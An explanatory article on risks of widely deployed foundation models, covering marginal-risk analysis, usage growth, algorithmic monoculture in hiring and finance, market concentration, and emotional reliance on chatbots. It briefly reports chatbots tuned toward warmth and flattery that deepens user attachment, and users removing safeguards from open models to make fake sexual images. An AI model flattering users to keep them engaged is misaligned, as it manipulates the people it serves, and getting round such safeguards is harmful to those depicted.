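# Risks from the wider use of foundation models, and how far social norms and markets can contain them

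## What foundation models are and how their spread changes the risks

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, so it comes to underlie many products. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app run on such models, as do a growning number of search engines, programming tools and office programs, often without users knowing which model they are using. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a survey by more than a hundred authors from Stanford University.

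Training usually starts with self-supervision, in which the developer hides part of the data and the model has to predict it. BERT, a language model from Google, had to fill the blank in sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts". Nobody has to label the data by hand, so developers can train on as much as they can collect and process. The resulting model is unfinished, and someone still has to adapt it, either by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or by writing instructions in ordinary language. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" for this reason. They thought "language model" was too narrow, since some of these models handle images or protein sequences, and that "general-purpose model" missed the need for adaptation.

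ChatGPT and the conversational features of Microsoft's Bing search engine are both built on OpenAI's GPT models (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024, *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*). An improvement or a defect in GPT can therefore reach both products at once. Systems that share a model can also make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same cases.

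Deploying a model, which means putting it to use outside the laboratory, is a separate decision from building it, and most of the effects on the public begin with deployment. Bommasani and colleagues also observed that a particular system with particular users is easier to reason about than a foundation model that anyone might adapt to anything. Most of the difficulty in discussing the risks comes from this adaptability.

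### Hazard, risk, harm and marginal risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm. When a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a small child, the hazard is that the chatbot might give the wrong dose. This hazard exists even if no child has ever taken too much. The harm would be an overdose. Risk combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad that harm would be. A parent who checks the chatbot's answer against the label on the bottle faces the same hazard as one who doesn't, but a much smaller risk.

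If *p* is the chance that one use ends in harm, *s* the size of that harm and *N* the number of uses, the expected harm is roughly *N* × *p* × *s*. Suppose, for illustration, that one such question in a million ends with a child in hospital. No individual parent would worry much about those odds, but a billion questions would put about a thousand children in hospital. The formula is crude, because it assumes that harms add up, which they often don't, but it explains how a product can be safe enough for each user and still do a lot of damage.

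Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what existing tools already made possible. If the parent would have guessed without the chatbot, the chatbot may well have lowered the risk, in which case its marginal risk is negative. If the parent would have rung a pharmacist, the chatbot has probably raised the risk. So the same wrong answers, at the same rate, can count for or against the technology depending on the comparison, and people who disagree about AI risk are quite often disagreeing about the comparison without noticing.

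Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to bring some order to this. Their subject was open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are widely available for download. They asked anyone claiming a danger from misuse to work through six steps:

1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
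3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could answer the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, although Photoshop had made these possible for years and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. Users could fine-tune an open model on one specific person and then pass it to people with no skill, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for security holes in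 software, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too.

That second verdict dates from February 2024 and rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called its strongest frontier model, and at first gave access only to a group of trusted cyber defenders (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google's caution suggests that at least one developer no longer takes the old assumption for granted, and that estimates of marginal risk go out of date as models improve, though it doesn't prove that the balance has shifted.

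### Three lines along which use widens

Deployment widens as more people use a model, use it for more consequential tasks, and give it more power to act. In the fever question, *N* rises as more parents ask. If a clinic adopts the same model to draft doses for very sick patients, *s* rises, though *p* may fall if a nurse reads every draft. If the clinic then lets an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) place the medicine order by itself, no nurse reviews the order and might catch a mistake.

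The growth in users is the easiest to document. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, gives a "collective" figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, whom outside developers can reach through ChatGPT. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying onstage that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. The two companies' totals should not be added together, because OpenAI's is weekly and Alphabet's is monthly, and many people use both products.

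These counts leave out some of the spread. Other companies' software can call a model through a programming interface (API), and the people using that software may have no account with the model's developer. Rijo reports that traffic through Google's interfaces for its own models rose in a year from 7 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute.

It is harder to tell whether the tasks have become more consequential. The best official evidence for business use is a fortnightly, nationally representative survey of American firms. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The share had risen to 24.6% by the two weeks ending on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy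 Kent Applied. The chart also shows the share in health care and social assistance rising from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% by the same date.

These percentages count a corner shop and a hospital chain equally. When a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weights firms by their number of employees, the share for the winter of 2025–26 rises from 18% to 32%. The percentages also can't be compared with older figures, because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", which is much broader.

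The bigger limitation is that the survey's headline rate measures how many firms use AI, which is a poor measure of how much is at stake. A clinic that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter counts the same as one that uses it to read scans. The rise in health care makes it likely that firms are starting to use models for higher-stakes work, but this evidence is indirect.

Some foundation models can also act for their users. OpenAI's September announcements included agents that "can take on ongoing responsibilities". *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese press account, describes the main product, dots, as an assistant with its own cloud computer and browser that works around the clock, even after its owner logs off. Another Chinese press account, *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (三易生活, 2026), reports more than 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex together.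 That is about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so only a minority seem to hand over whole jobs. The true share may be higher, because people also delegate tasks through ordinary chatbots. Pichai said Gemini app users were already making "complex, multi-step agentic queries", and Google plans to bring agents into Search next to handle bookings and purchases.

### What a test of the model cannot show

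In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on foundation models with openly available weights. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* gives the report's central claim about the future, which is that new effects arise from where and how the technology meets people and systems such as the economy, "not from foundation models alone". Tests help measure what a model can do, but they cannot show in advance all the ways people will use it.

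The agency's first example is the deepfake, a fabricated but realistic image or video of a real person. A foreign agent who makes one to disrupt an American election poses a risk, and NTIA argues that the risk grows when high school students everywhere can make fake videos of their classmates. A laboratory test would show in both cases that the model can produce a convincing fake. The cases differ in who has the tool and whom they know. Election officials and social media companies may be watching for foreign interference, but they are probably not watching students' group chats.

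Lending, the other example, is more about the stakes of the task than the number of users. A biased model does limited damage when people use it to write birthday poems. When a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan, the same bias leads the bank to refuse some applicants. NTIA makes the same point about health care and prison terms.

Testing does seem able to rule out some hazards, since a model that cannot produce a convincing face is no use to a school bully. It can also find bias, in the lending case perhaps before any bank has signed a contract. But a test covers only the model as it stood that day, and users can adapt it afterwards. The fine-tuned models in the study by Kapoor and colleagues could make sexual images of specific people because users had trained them to. A bias test also will not show which bank will buy the model, where the bank will set its cut-off, or whether a loan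 officer will ever overrule the result. This supports the argument that risk depends on how a model is used, though that argument is weaker as a case against testing.

It also limits how useful the six steps above can be. An analyst has to name a threat before assessing it, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework does not cover "unknown unknowns". NTIA declined to say whether the marginal risks of open models outweigh the benefits overall, and advised policymakers to keep monitoring and be ready to adapt.

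### Who bears the cost, and what restrains behaviour

Suppose a company discovers that its software for screening job applicants makes racially biased recommendations. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues use this case to show that people in different positions see different risks. Policymakers and civil society may worry about individual rights and fairness, while the company is more likely to worry about its reputation and sales. These concerns may lead to the same repair if the bias becomes public, but may not if it stays hidden.

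Economists call a cost that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer an externality. The rejected applicant neither sold nor bought the screening software, so the seller and buyer don't have to count the applicant's loss when they agree on a price. The girl in the fake video can't take her custom elsewhere either, because she was never a customer. The parent with the feverish child is better placed, because the family harmed by a bad answer is also the one using the chatbot. It can complain or switch to a rival if it works out that the chatbot was at fault.

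Price is only one restraint on behaviour. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig distinguished four: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical or technical design of things. Smoking is one of the book's examples. The law forbids selling cigarettes to children, and norms discourage smoking in someone else's car without asking. Price limits how many packs a smoker can afford, and the design of the cigarette, such as its nicotine content, affects how hard it is to quit.

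In the school deepfake case, law, social norms, the market and technical design all apply, but each has a weakness. Law can punish the student who spreads the video, but Kapoor and colleagues doubted how well such laws would work where the channels are anonymous or encrypted. The effect of norms depends on whether classmates are disgusted or amused. The market gives the victim no leverage, although an app store or a payment company could drop the app that made the video. Technical design works fairly well while the model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can block such requests. With an open model, users can get around the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. It also matters how quickly platforms remove the video and how well the school supports the victim. These responses are a small example of resilience, a society's capacity to withstand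 harm, recover from it and adapt.

Lessig also stressed that law can work through the other three restraints. A cigarette tax, for example, works through price. Private restraint and regulation therefore overlap more than the usual debate assumes, and containing risks without new law still involves existing law. Courts already hear negligence claims, and insurers already price the chance of losing one. The spread of foundation models raises the questions of which hazards wider use creates, and which of them norms, markets, technical design and existing law can contain without new law.

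## Many decisions resting on the same few models

Suppose three employers each screen job applicants with software that wrongly rejects one good applicant in a hundred. If the three programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all three reject the same good applicant is one in a million. If the employers all use the same program, the chance is one in a hundred. Either way, if a hundred good applicants apply to all three firms, there will be about three wrongful rejections in total. With separate programs, almost everyone wrongly rejected by one employer still gets past the other two, but with a shared program, all three employers reject the same person.

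The rough formula for expected harm, *N* × *p* × *s*, misses this difference because it treats the third rejection as no worse than the first. A shared mistake is also harder to spot, because an applicant whom every firm rejects starts to look unqualified.

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. The term covers employers who share one model or use different models that behave alike. When every decision-maker rejects the same person, researchers call it systemic exclusion.

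### How a more accurate tool can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even in ordinary times. The comparison with farming suggests otherwise, with better harvests in most years and an occasional disaster. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The candidates differ in their true value, which neither firm can see. Each firm ranks them using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than a human, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while two humans make their mistakes independently. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its list.

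A small example, calculated here from one version of their model, shows the problem. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 59%. Each pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by 2 for the humans and by 2.15 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

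| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both choose it, and each ends up with 1.233 instead of the 1.241 it would have had if both had used human evaluators. The loss comes from the second hire, because a firm that hires second from the shared list is affected by any mistake in it, whereas a second human reassesses the remaining candidates and may choose a good one whom the first evaluator ranked last. In this example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% of the time when they use two humans.

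Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a trap exists whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Then, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, and that leaves both firms worse off than if both had used humans.

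The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one, firms that share the algorithm hire people worth about 4% less in total than firms that use humans. In another, with three firms, the average hire is worth .551 when the firms share the algorithm and .552 when they use humans. The loss disappears under one standard model of ranking errors, and if the algorithm is much better than the humans, sharing it is better for everyone.

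*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that, with any number of firms, the firms' hires are worth at least half of what the best possible choice of advisers would have produced. This guarantee depends on every adviser, human or machine, being more likely than not to rank any two candidates in the right order. If the advice is biased, so that it tends to rank some good candidates below worse ones, the guarantee weakens and can fail completely. This exception matters because many critics of hiring software are worried about bias.

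### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Employers today can choose among hundreds of language models, so it may seem that they would have to go out of their way to create a monoculture. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether the models really differ. They used three sets of data:

- the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face
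- the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University
- the scores that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

Two good models will agree most of the time because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. A question on Helm has three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. Actual pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, chance agreement would be about 13%, and the actual rate was 42%.

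Résumés have no correct score, so the researchers scored 450 of the pairings by hand and checked whether the models' scores differed from the human scores in the same direction. They did, and the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones.

This is partly because models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more on their mistakes. But more accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. In the oddest case, a model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

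The reason better models make more similar errors is less clear. Perhaps careless mistakes disappear first, leaving errors on questions that have a tempting wrong answer or an incorrect answer key. An incorrect key would make the finding less alarming, because good models would be marked wrong together for correct answers. This could also affect the résumé results, where the researchers' own scores served as the answer key and any flaws in them would make good models appear to err together.

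Shared errors also weaken a popular safeguard, in which one model checks another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A clinic that asks a second model to check the first one's doses may therefore get less protection than it expects.

### What happens to people who apply for jobs

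Kim and colleagues then considered 20 firms that advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranks applicants independently and at random, a given person has a 75% chance of missing out at each firm and about a 0.3% chance (0.75 to the power 20) of missing out at all 20. If all the firms rank applicants identically, the same 75% get no interview anywhere. When each simulated firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

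The 0.3% is what a lottery would produce, and nobody wants employers to hire that way. Some of the 20% were probably poor matches for the job, as the researchers acknowledge, and any competent method would reject them repeatedly. The 20% therefore doesn't measure how many people were treated unfairly, but it does show that a choice of 20 language models gives applicants far fewer than 20 separate chances.

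*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, September 2026) examined who gets shut out of job interviews. The researchers showed models from ten companies a job vacancy and two invented candidates, and asked each model to choose one to interview. They varied the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age, and ran every version 20 times, across 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that candidate less than half the time. If each model's preference were a coin toss, about 1% of candidates would be excluded.

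The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, which turns a base model that has learned only to predict text into an assistant that follows instructions. The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates and the post-trained ones 17.3%. Most of the increase seems to come from a useful change, since the post-trained models gave more weight to skills, degrees and job titles, and so their judgements of who was suitable agreed more. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, and averaged 20.1% for the older groups and 14.5% for the younger ones.

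Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the inequality worse, and the gap between the best- and worst-placed groups did grow from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points. But the ratio shrank. The worst-placed group was nearly three times as likely to be excluded before post-training and less than twice as likely afterwards. The study also used fairly small open models and invented profiles without full résumés. The age bias still deserves attention because it ran in the same direction in most of the models, so an older applicant can't escape it by applying to a firm with a different supplier.

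The best evidence from real hiring predates the use of language models in recruitment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants through online games. The records cover about 3.4 million people and 156 employers. Pymetrics usually built a separate classifier for each position, but 42 classifiers served more than one company.

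Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. The researchers estimate that an applicant would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, whereas 10 would be enough if the decisions were independent. They compared this to an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, where the rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce, so the many faults in the older way of hiring differed from firm to firm.

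Pymetrics' records also show that averages can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the company's recommendations passed the usual American test for discrimination, under which investigators may look more closely if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. But when each position was considered separately, about 11% of the classifiers failed the test for Black applicants, even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each one.

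### When applicants gain from a shared ranking

The best objection to the worry about exclusion is that a firm with a vacancy usually fills it. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large job market with a fixed number of places. Every place gets filled whether the firms share an algorithm or each use their own, so the same number of people find work. Sharing an algorithm changes who gets the places and which employer each successful applicant ends up with.

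When firms share an algorithm, an applicant who scores well gets offers from many of them and can take the best one. When they evaluate applicants separately, offers are more scattered, and more people have to settle for a firm they like less. So applicants as a group do better with the shared algorithm, but firms do worse. With many independent evaluations, a strong candidate whom one firm underrates will probably impress another, so nearly all the strongest candidates find places somewhere. If the shared algorithm underrates a strong candidate, every firm using it makes the same mistake.

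Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with real résumés and language models and found the expected gains for applicants. A shared model also helped people who could make only a few applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The results for firms matched the theory less closely. Firms did worst with a single, randomly chosen model, as predicted, but they did best with the newest models from five companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection did, but their extra accuracy more than made up for the lost variety.

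In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) push the objection further. Even if two firms use the same ranking, the second may hire someone the first rejected, because the first firm's top candidate has left the pool and the runner-up now ranks highest. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. They think the better argument from critics of monoculture is that information is lost when nobody gets a second opinion. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so this scepticism about exclusion comes from someone who takes monoculture seriously.

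The objection works well for jobs and university places, where the number of openings is more or less fixed, but less well for loans. A bank that turns down one borrower does not have to lend the money to the next, and if every bank uses the same score and the same cut-off, a borrower below it gets no loan at all. Hedden and Raghavan agree that with a fixed cut-off, separate algorithms would let more people through. A fixed cut-off seems quite realistic for credit, although they consider it unrealistic for hiring, where it would mean that separate algorithms create more jobs.

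Peng and Garg also say that their results do not address bias. If a shared model marks down older people, total employment may stay the same while older people hold fewer of the jobs.

### How much agreement is too much

Two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest questions in an exam, so shared mistakes alone don't show that they copied. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applies this reasoning to the evidence on language models, reanalysing the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.

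One study borrowed a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. It counted agreement between models as a sign of monoculture only when ability and difficulty didn't explain it. The study applied the method to each answer option separately, to allow for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Most of the apparent correlations between models then shrank a great deal, and for some pairs they became slightly negative.

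Their second experiment suggests otherwise. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the method found almost no excess agreement, though models from one company presumably have a lot in common. This was because it classed any question that all these models got wrong as hard. As the researchers added other companies' models, the agreement among OpenAI's models became visible again. So the Helm models may agree because some questions are hard, or they may be so alike that the method can't distinguish a hard question from a shared weakness. Jo and colleagues say these two experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

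Every firm rejects the applicant either way, but the distinction matters a lot for the remedy. If a case is hard for everyone, human recruiters would make the same mistake, and a wider choice of models would not help. A human reviewer might help if the models share a weakness that people do not have. There is some evidence of such a weakness. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which language models judged CVs more alike than human-resources professionals did.

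### Outages and financial shocks

Shared models can also stop working. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and its video generator Sora went down for more than four hours. OpenAI explained that its engineers had installed a new monitoring service, which overloaded the software that manages its servers. The engineers then struggled to remove the service because they needed the overloaded software to do it.

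The four-hour outage cut off every product that depended on the interface at once, and the makers of those products could do little except wait or switch to another supplier. The harm was probably modest, because at that time most people could put off whatever they were using the model for. The same outage would do more harm in a hospital that relied on a model to draft doses and no longer had the staff to do it by hand. Insurers also worry about such failures, because a single one could bring thousands of claims at once.

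In finance, firms that rely on similar models could make the same trades at the same time, as well as fail together. If many funds ask these models how to respond to the same bad news, they may all try to sell at once, and the falling price then gives others a reason to sell. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators in the major economies, listed both correlated trading and dependence on a few suppliers among its main concerns in a November 2024 report on AI. Its October 2025 follow-up found that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring either.

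The idea predates language models. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote two legal scholars, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, on the last financial crisis, when "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" as the economy changed. Evidence about today's models is thin. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* mentions one field study from 2026, which found monoculture emerging in the cryptocurrency market as traders gained access to generative AI. Cryptocurrency is a small and unusual part of finance, and nobody has yet traced a general market crash to shared language models.

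### A few leaders and close followers

How serious these hazards become depends partly on how many firms supply the models. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Vipra and Korinek (2023) predicted that a few firms would dominate the most capable models and that competition would be fierce among the rest. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but each extra use costs very little, so the average cost falls as a firm gains customers. Leading models also require scarce chips and engineers, while slightly weaker models need fewer of both.

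They went further and argued that the market for the best models tended towards natural monopoly, in which a single firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. They warned that heavy reliance on one model or a handful would create "systemic risks and vulnerabilities". They also saw a possible advantage, since a dominant firm has less reason to rush out unsafe products. When they wrote, in mid-2023, OpenAI was the clear leader.

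*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a way to test the prediction. For each major open model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap between open and closed models grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the lag on the day of release is a fairer guide to the trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with little pattern to the rises and falls. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In a ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four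 models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open.

Vipra and Korinek were right about the overall shape of the market. The natural monopoly has not emerged so far. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Raschka's comparison, but several other companies are close. A firm that tried to exploit its lead would have only a few months before customers could download something equally good.

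However, a benchmark score does not measure how many people use a model. In a review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantial sellers of closed models and called adoption of open ones "brutally concentrated" despite the large number on offer. If most businesses choose from the same few models, the many alternatives do little to spread the risk. Raschka also notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is larger.

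### Whether more sellers bring more diversity

Having more suppliers helps with outages. A business that can switch from one company's model to another's, or run an open model on its own machines, can keep working when a supplier's servers go down. But the backup has to be separate, because two suppliers that rent servers in the same data centre may fail together.

Extra sellers help much less against shared mistakes. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms that used the newest models from five different companies excluded only slightly more applicants than firms that chose at random from all 20 models. Both arrangements were far better than having every firm use one model, but far worse than independent judgement. Bone and colleagues tested ten models from ten companies in several countries and found that post-training had pushed most of them in the same direction on age. Competition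 may even make models more alike, since rivals aim for high scores on the same benchmarks and more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. If so, open models may become less useful as a second opinion as they catch up.

One reason different models may reject the same qualified people is that they were trained on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a small group of well-qualified people who happen to be missing from the data. Every model trained on that data may reject all of them, because nothing in it distinguishes them from unqualified people. If the group makes up one in a thousand of the population and the data covers a thousand people chosen at random, the chance that it includes nobody from the group is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. Training a second model on the same data doesn't change that chance. Collecting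 twice as much data cuts it to about 14%, and getting it below 1% takes almost five times as much.

Other mistakes come from chance in the training process. Cohen and colleagues show that retraining on the same data can help with these, provided the method meets certain conditions. Real language models learn from far larger collections of text, but many draw on the same public sources, so a group that hardly appears on the internet will be scarce in all their training data.

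An employer could add some variety by using a less popular model or keeping a human reviewer, and Bone and colleagues suggest that firms build their own data for post-training. But as in the table above, the employer pays for the variety, while much of the benefit goes to other firms and to applicants it will never meet. Existing checks don't do much to correct this. New York City, for example, requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied what happens when several firms share one. Audits that examine one employer's tool at a time could pass every tool without revealing that they all reject the same person.

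## Harms that build up from many harmless uses

Checking chatbot conversations one at a time, like auditing hiring tools one at a time, can miss harm that builds up across many uses. A man who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes after work does himself no harm and may well feel better. If he does it every evening for two years and stops ringing his friends, he has probably lost something, but nobody could identify a single conversation that caused the loss.

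Cumulative harm is harm that many uses produce together, although each is harmless or nearly so. The formula *N* × *p* × *s* is poorly suited to it, because it starts from the chance that a single use ends in harm. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week to read bug reports and each report takes an hour. The volunteer can keep up with ten reports a week, but if twenty arrive, half wait until the next week, when twenty more arrive. Someone who examined any one of the reports might find nothing wrong with it.

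Users may not notice the harm because it comes slowly and they have nothing to compare it with. A programmer who has relied on AI since college cannot know how skilled she would have become without it. Sellers see more than any single user, but they mostly see how much people use the product, so a person who comes back every night looks like a satisfied customer even if the use is harming them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this problem for skills. Usage data show people applying skills they already have, but not whether newcomers are acquiring any. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper argues that current data cannot show whether AI is already eroding learning at scale.

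A seller may also lack the staff to check for harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. And the burden can fall on an outsider, such as the volunteer with the bug reports, instead of the user or the seller.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for emotional support or other mental health help. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had. People who use chatbots for comfort would therefore look worse off than other users even if the chatbots had no effect or helped a little.

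Following the same people over time only partly solves this problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and about a year later 439 of them answered a second survey. Companionship use predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but they could not rule out that something else, such as a divorce, had caused both the companionship use and the lower well-being.

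*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. However, participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is a correlation even though the trial was randomised. Everyone also used a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have fared without one.

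The best randomised evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They varied a chatbot's warmth using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it friendlier or subtracted to make it more formal. They made five versions of an open model from Meta and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one, for a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or politics.

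The warm versions were more engaging than the cold ones, but their lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, on a scale from 0 to 100. People with a warm version also showed more attachment. They reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, averaged over the month, and this gap grew week by week. They also said more often that they would seek out AI companionship in future. Warmth had no measurable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general well-being, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large effect in either direction unlikely, at least within a month.

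About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. If that held for a million users, about 43,000 more people would show it, although hardly anyone would notice the change among their own friends. But the pattern is only a trend in weekly and daily ratings, and no participant received a diagnosis.

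Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions of the model and weaker with gushing ones. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level. They suspect that developers make models this warm by training them on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth appeals most. Firms may also profit from flattery if it keeps people talking.

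This trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones and had no group that went without a chatbot. A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), included such a group. It assigned people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for three weeks, and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the companion. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a small effect. Still, anyone who calls chatbots addictive has to explain the follow-up result.

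Together, the trials give fairly good evidence that a chatbot's manner can increase users' attachment to it, but little evidence that a few minutes of use a day makes the average person lonelier or more depressed.

### Distress in company figures and in lawsuits

Averages can hide a small group of users in serious trouble. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That was about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it had at the time. OpenAI estimated that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

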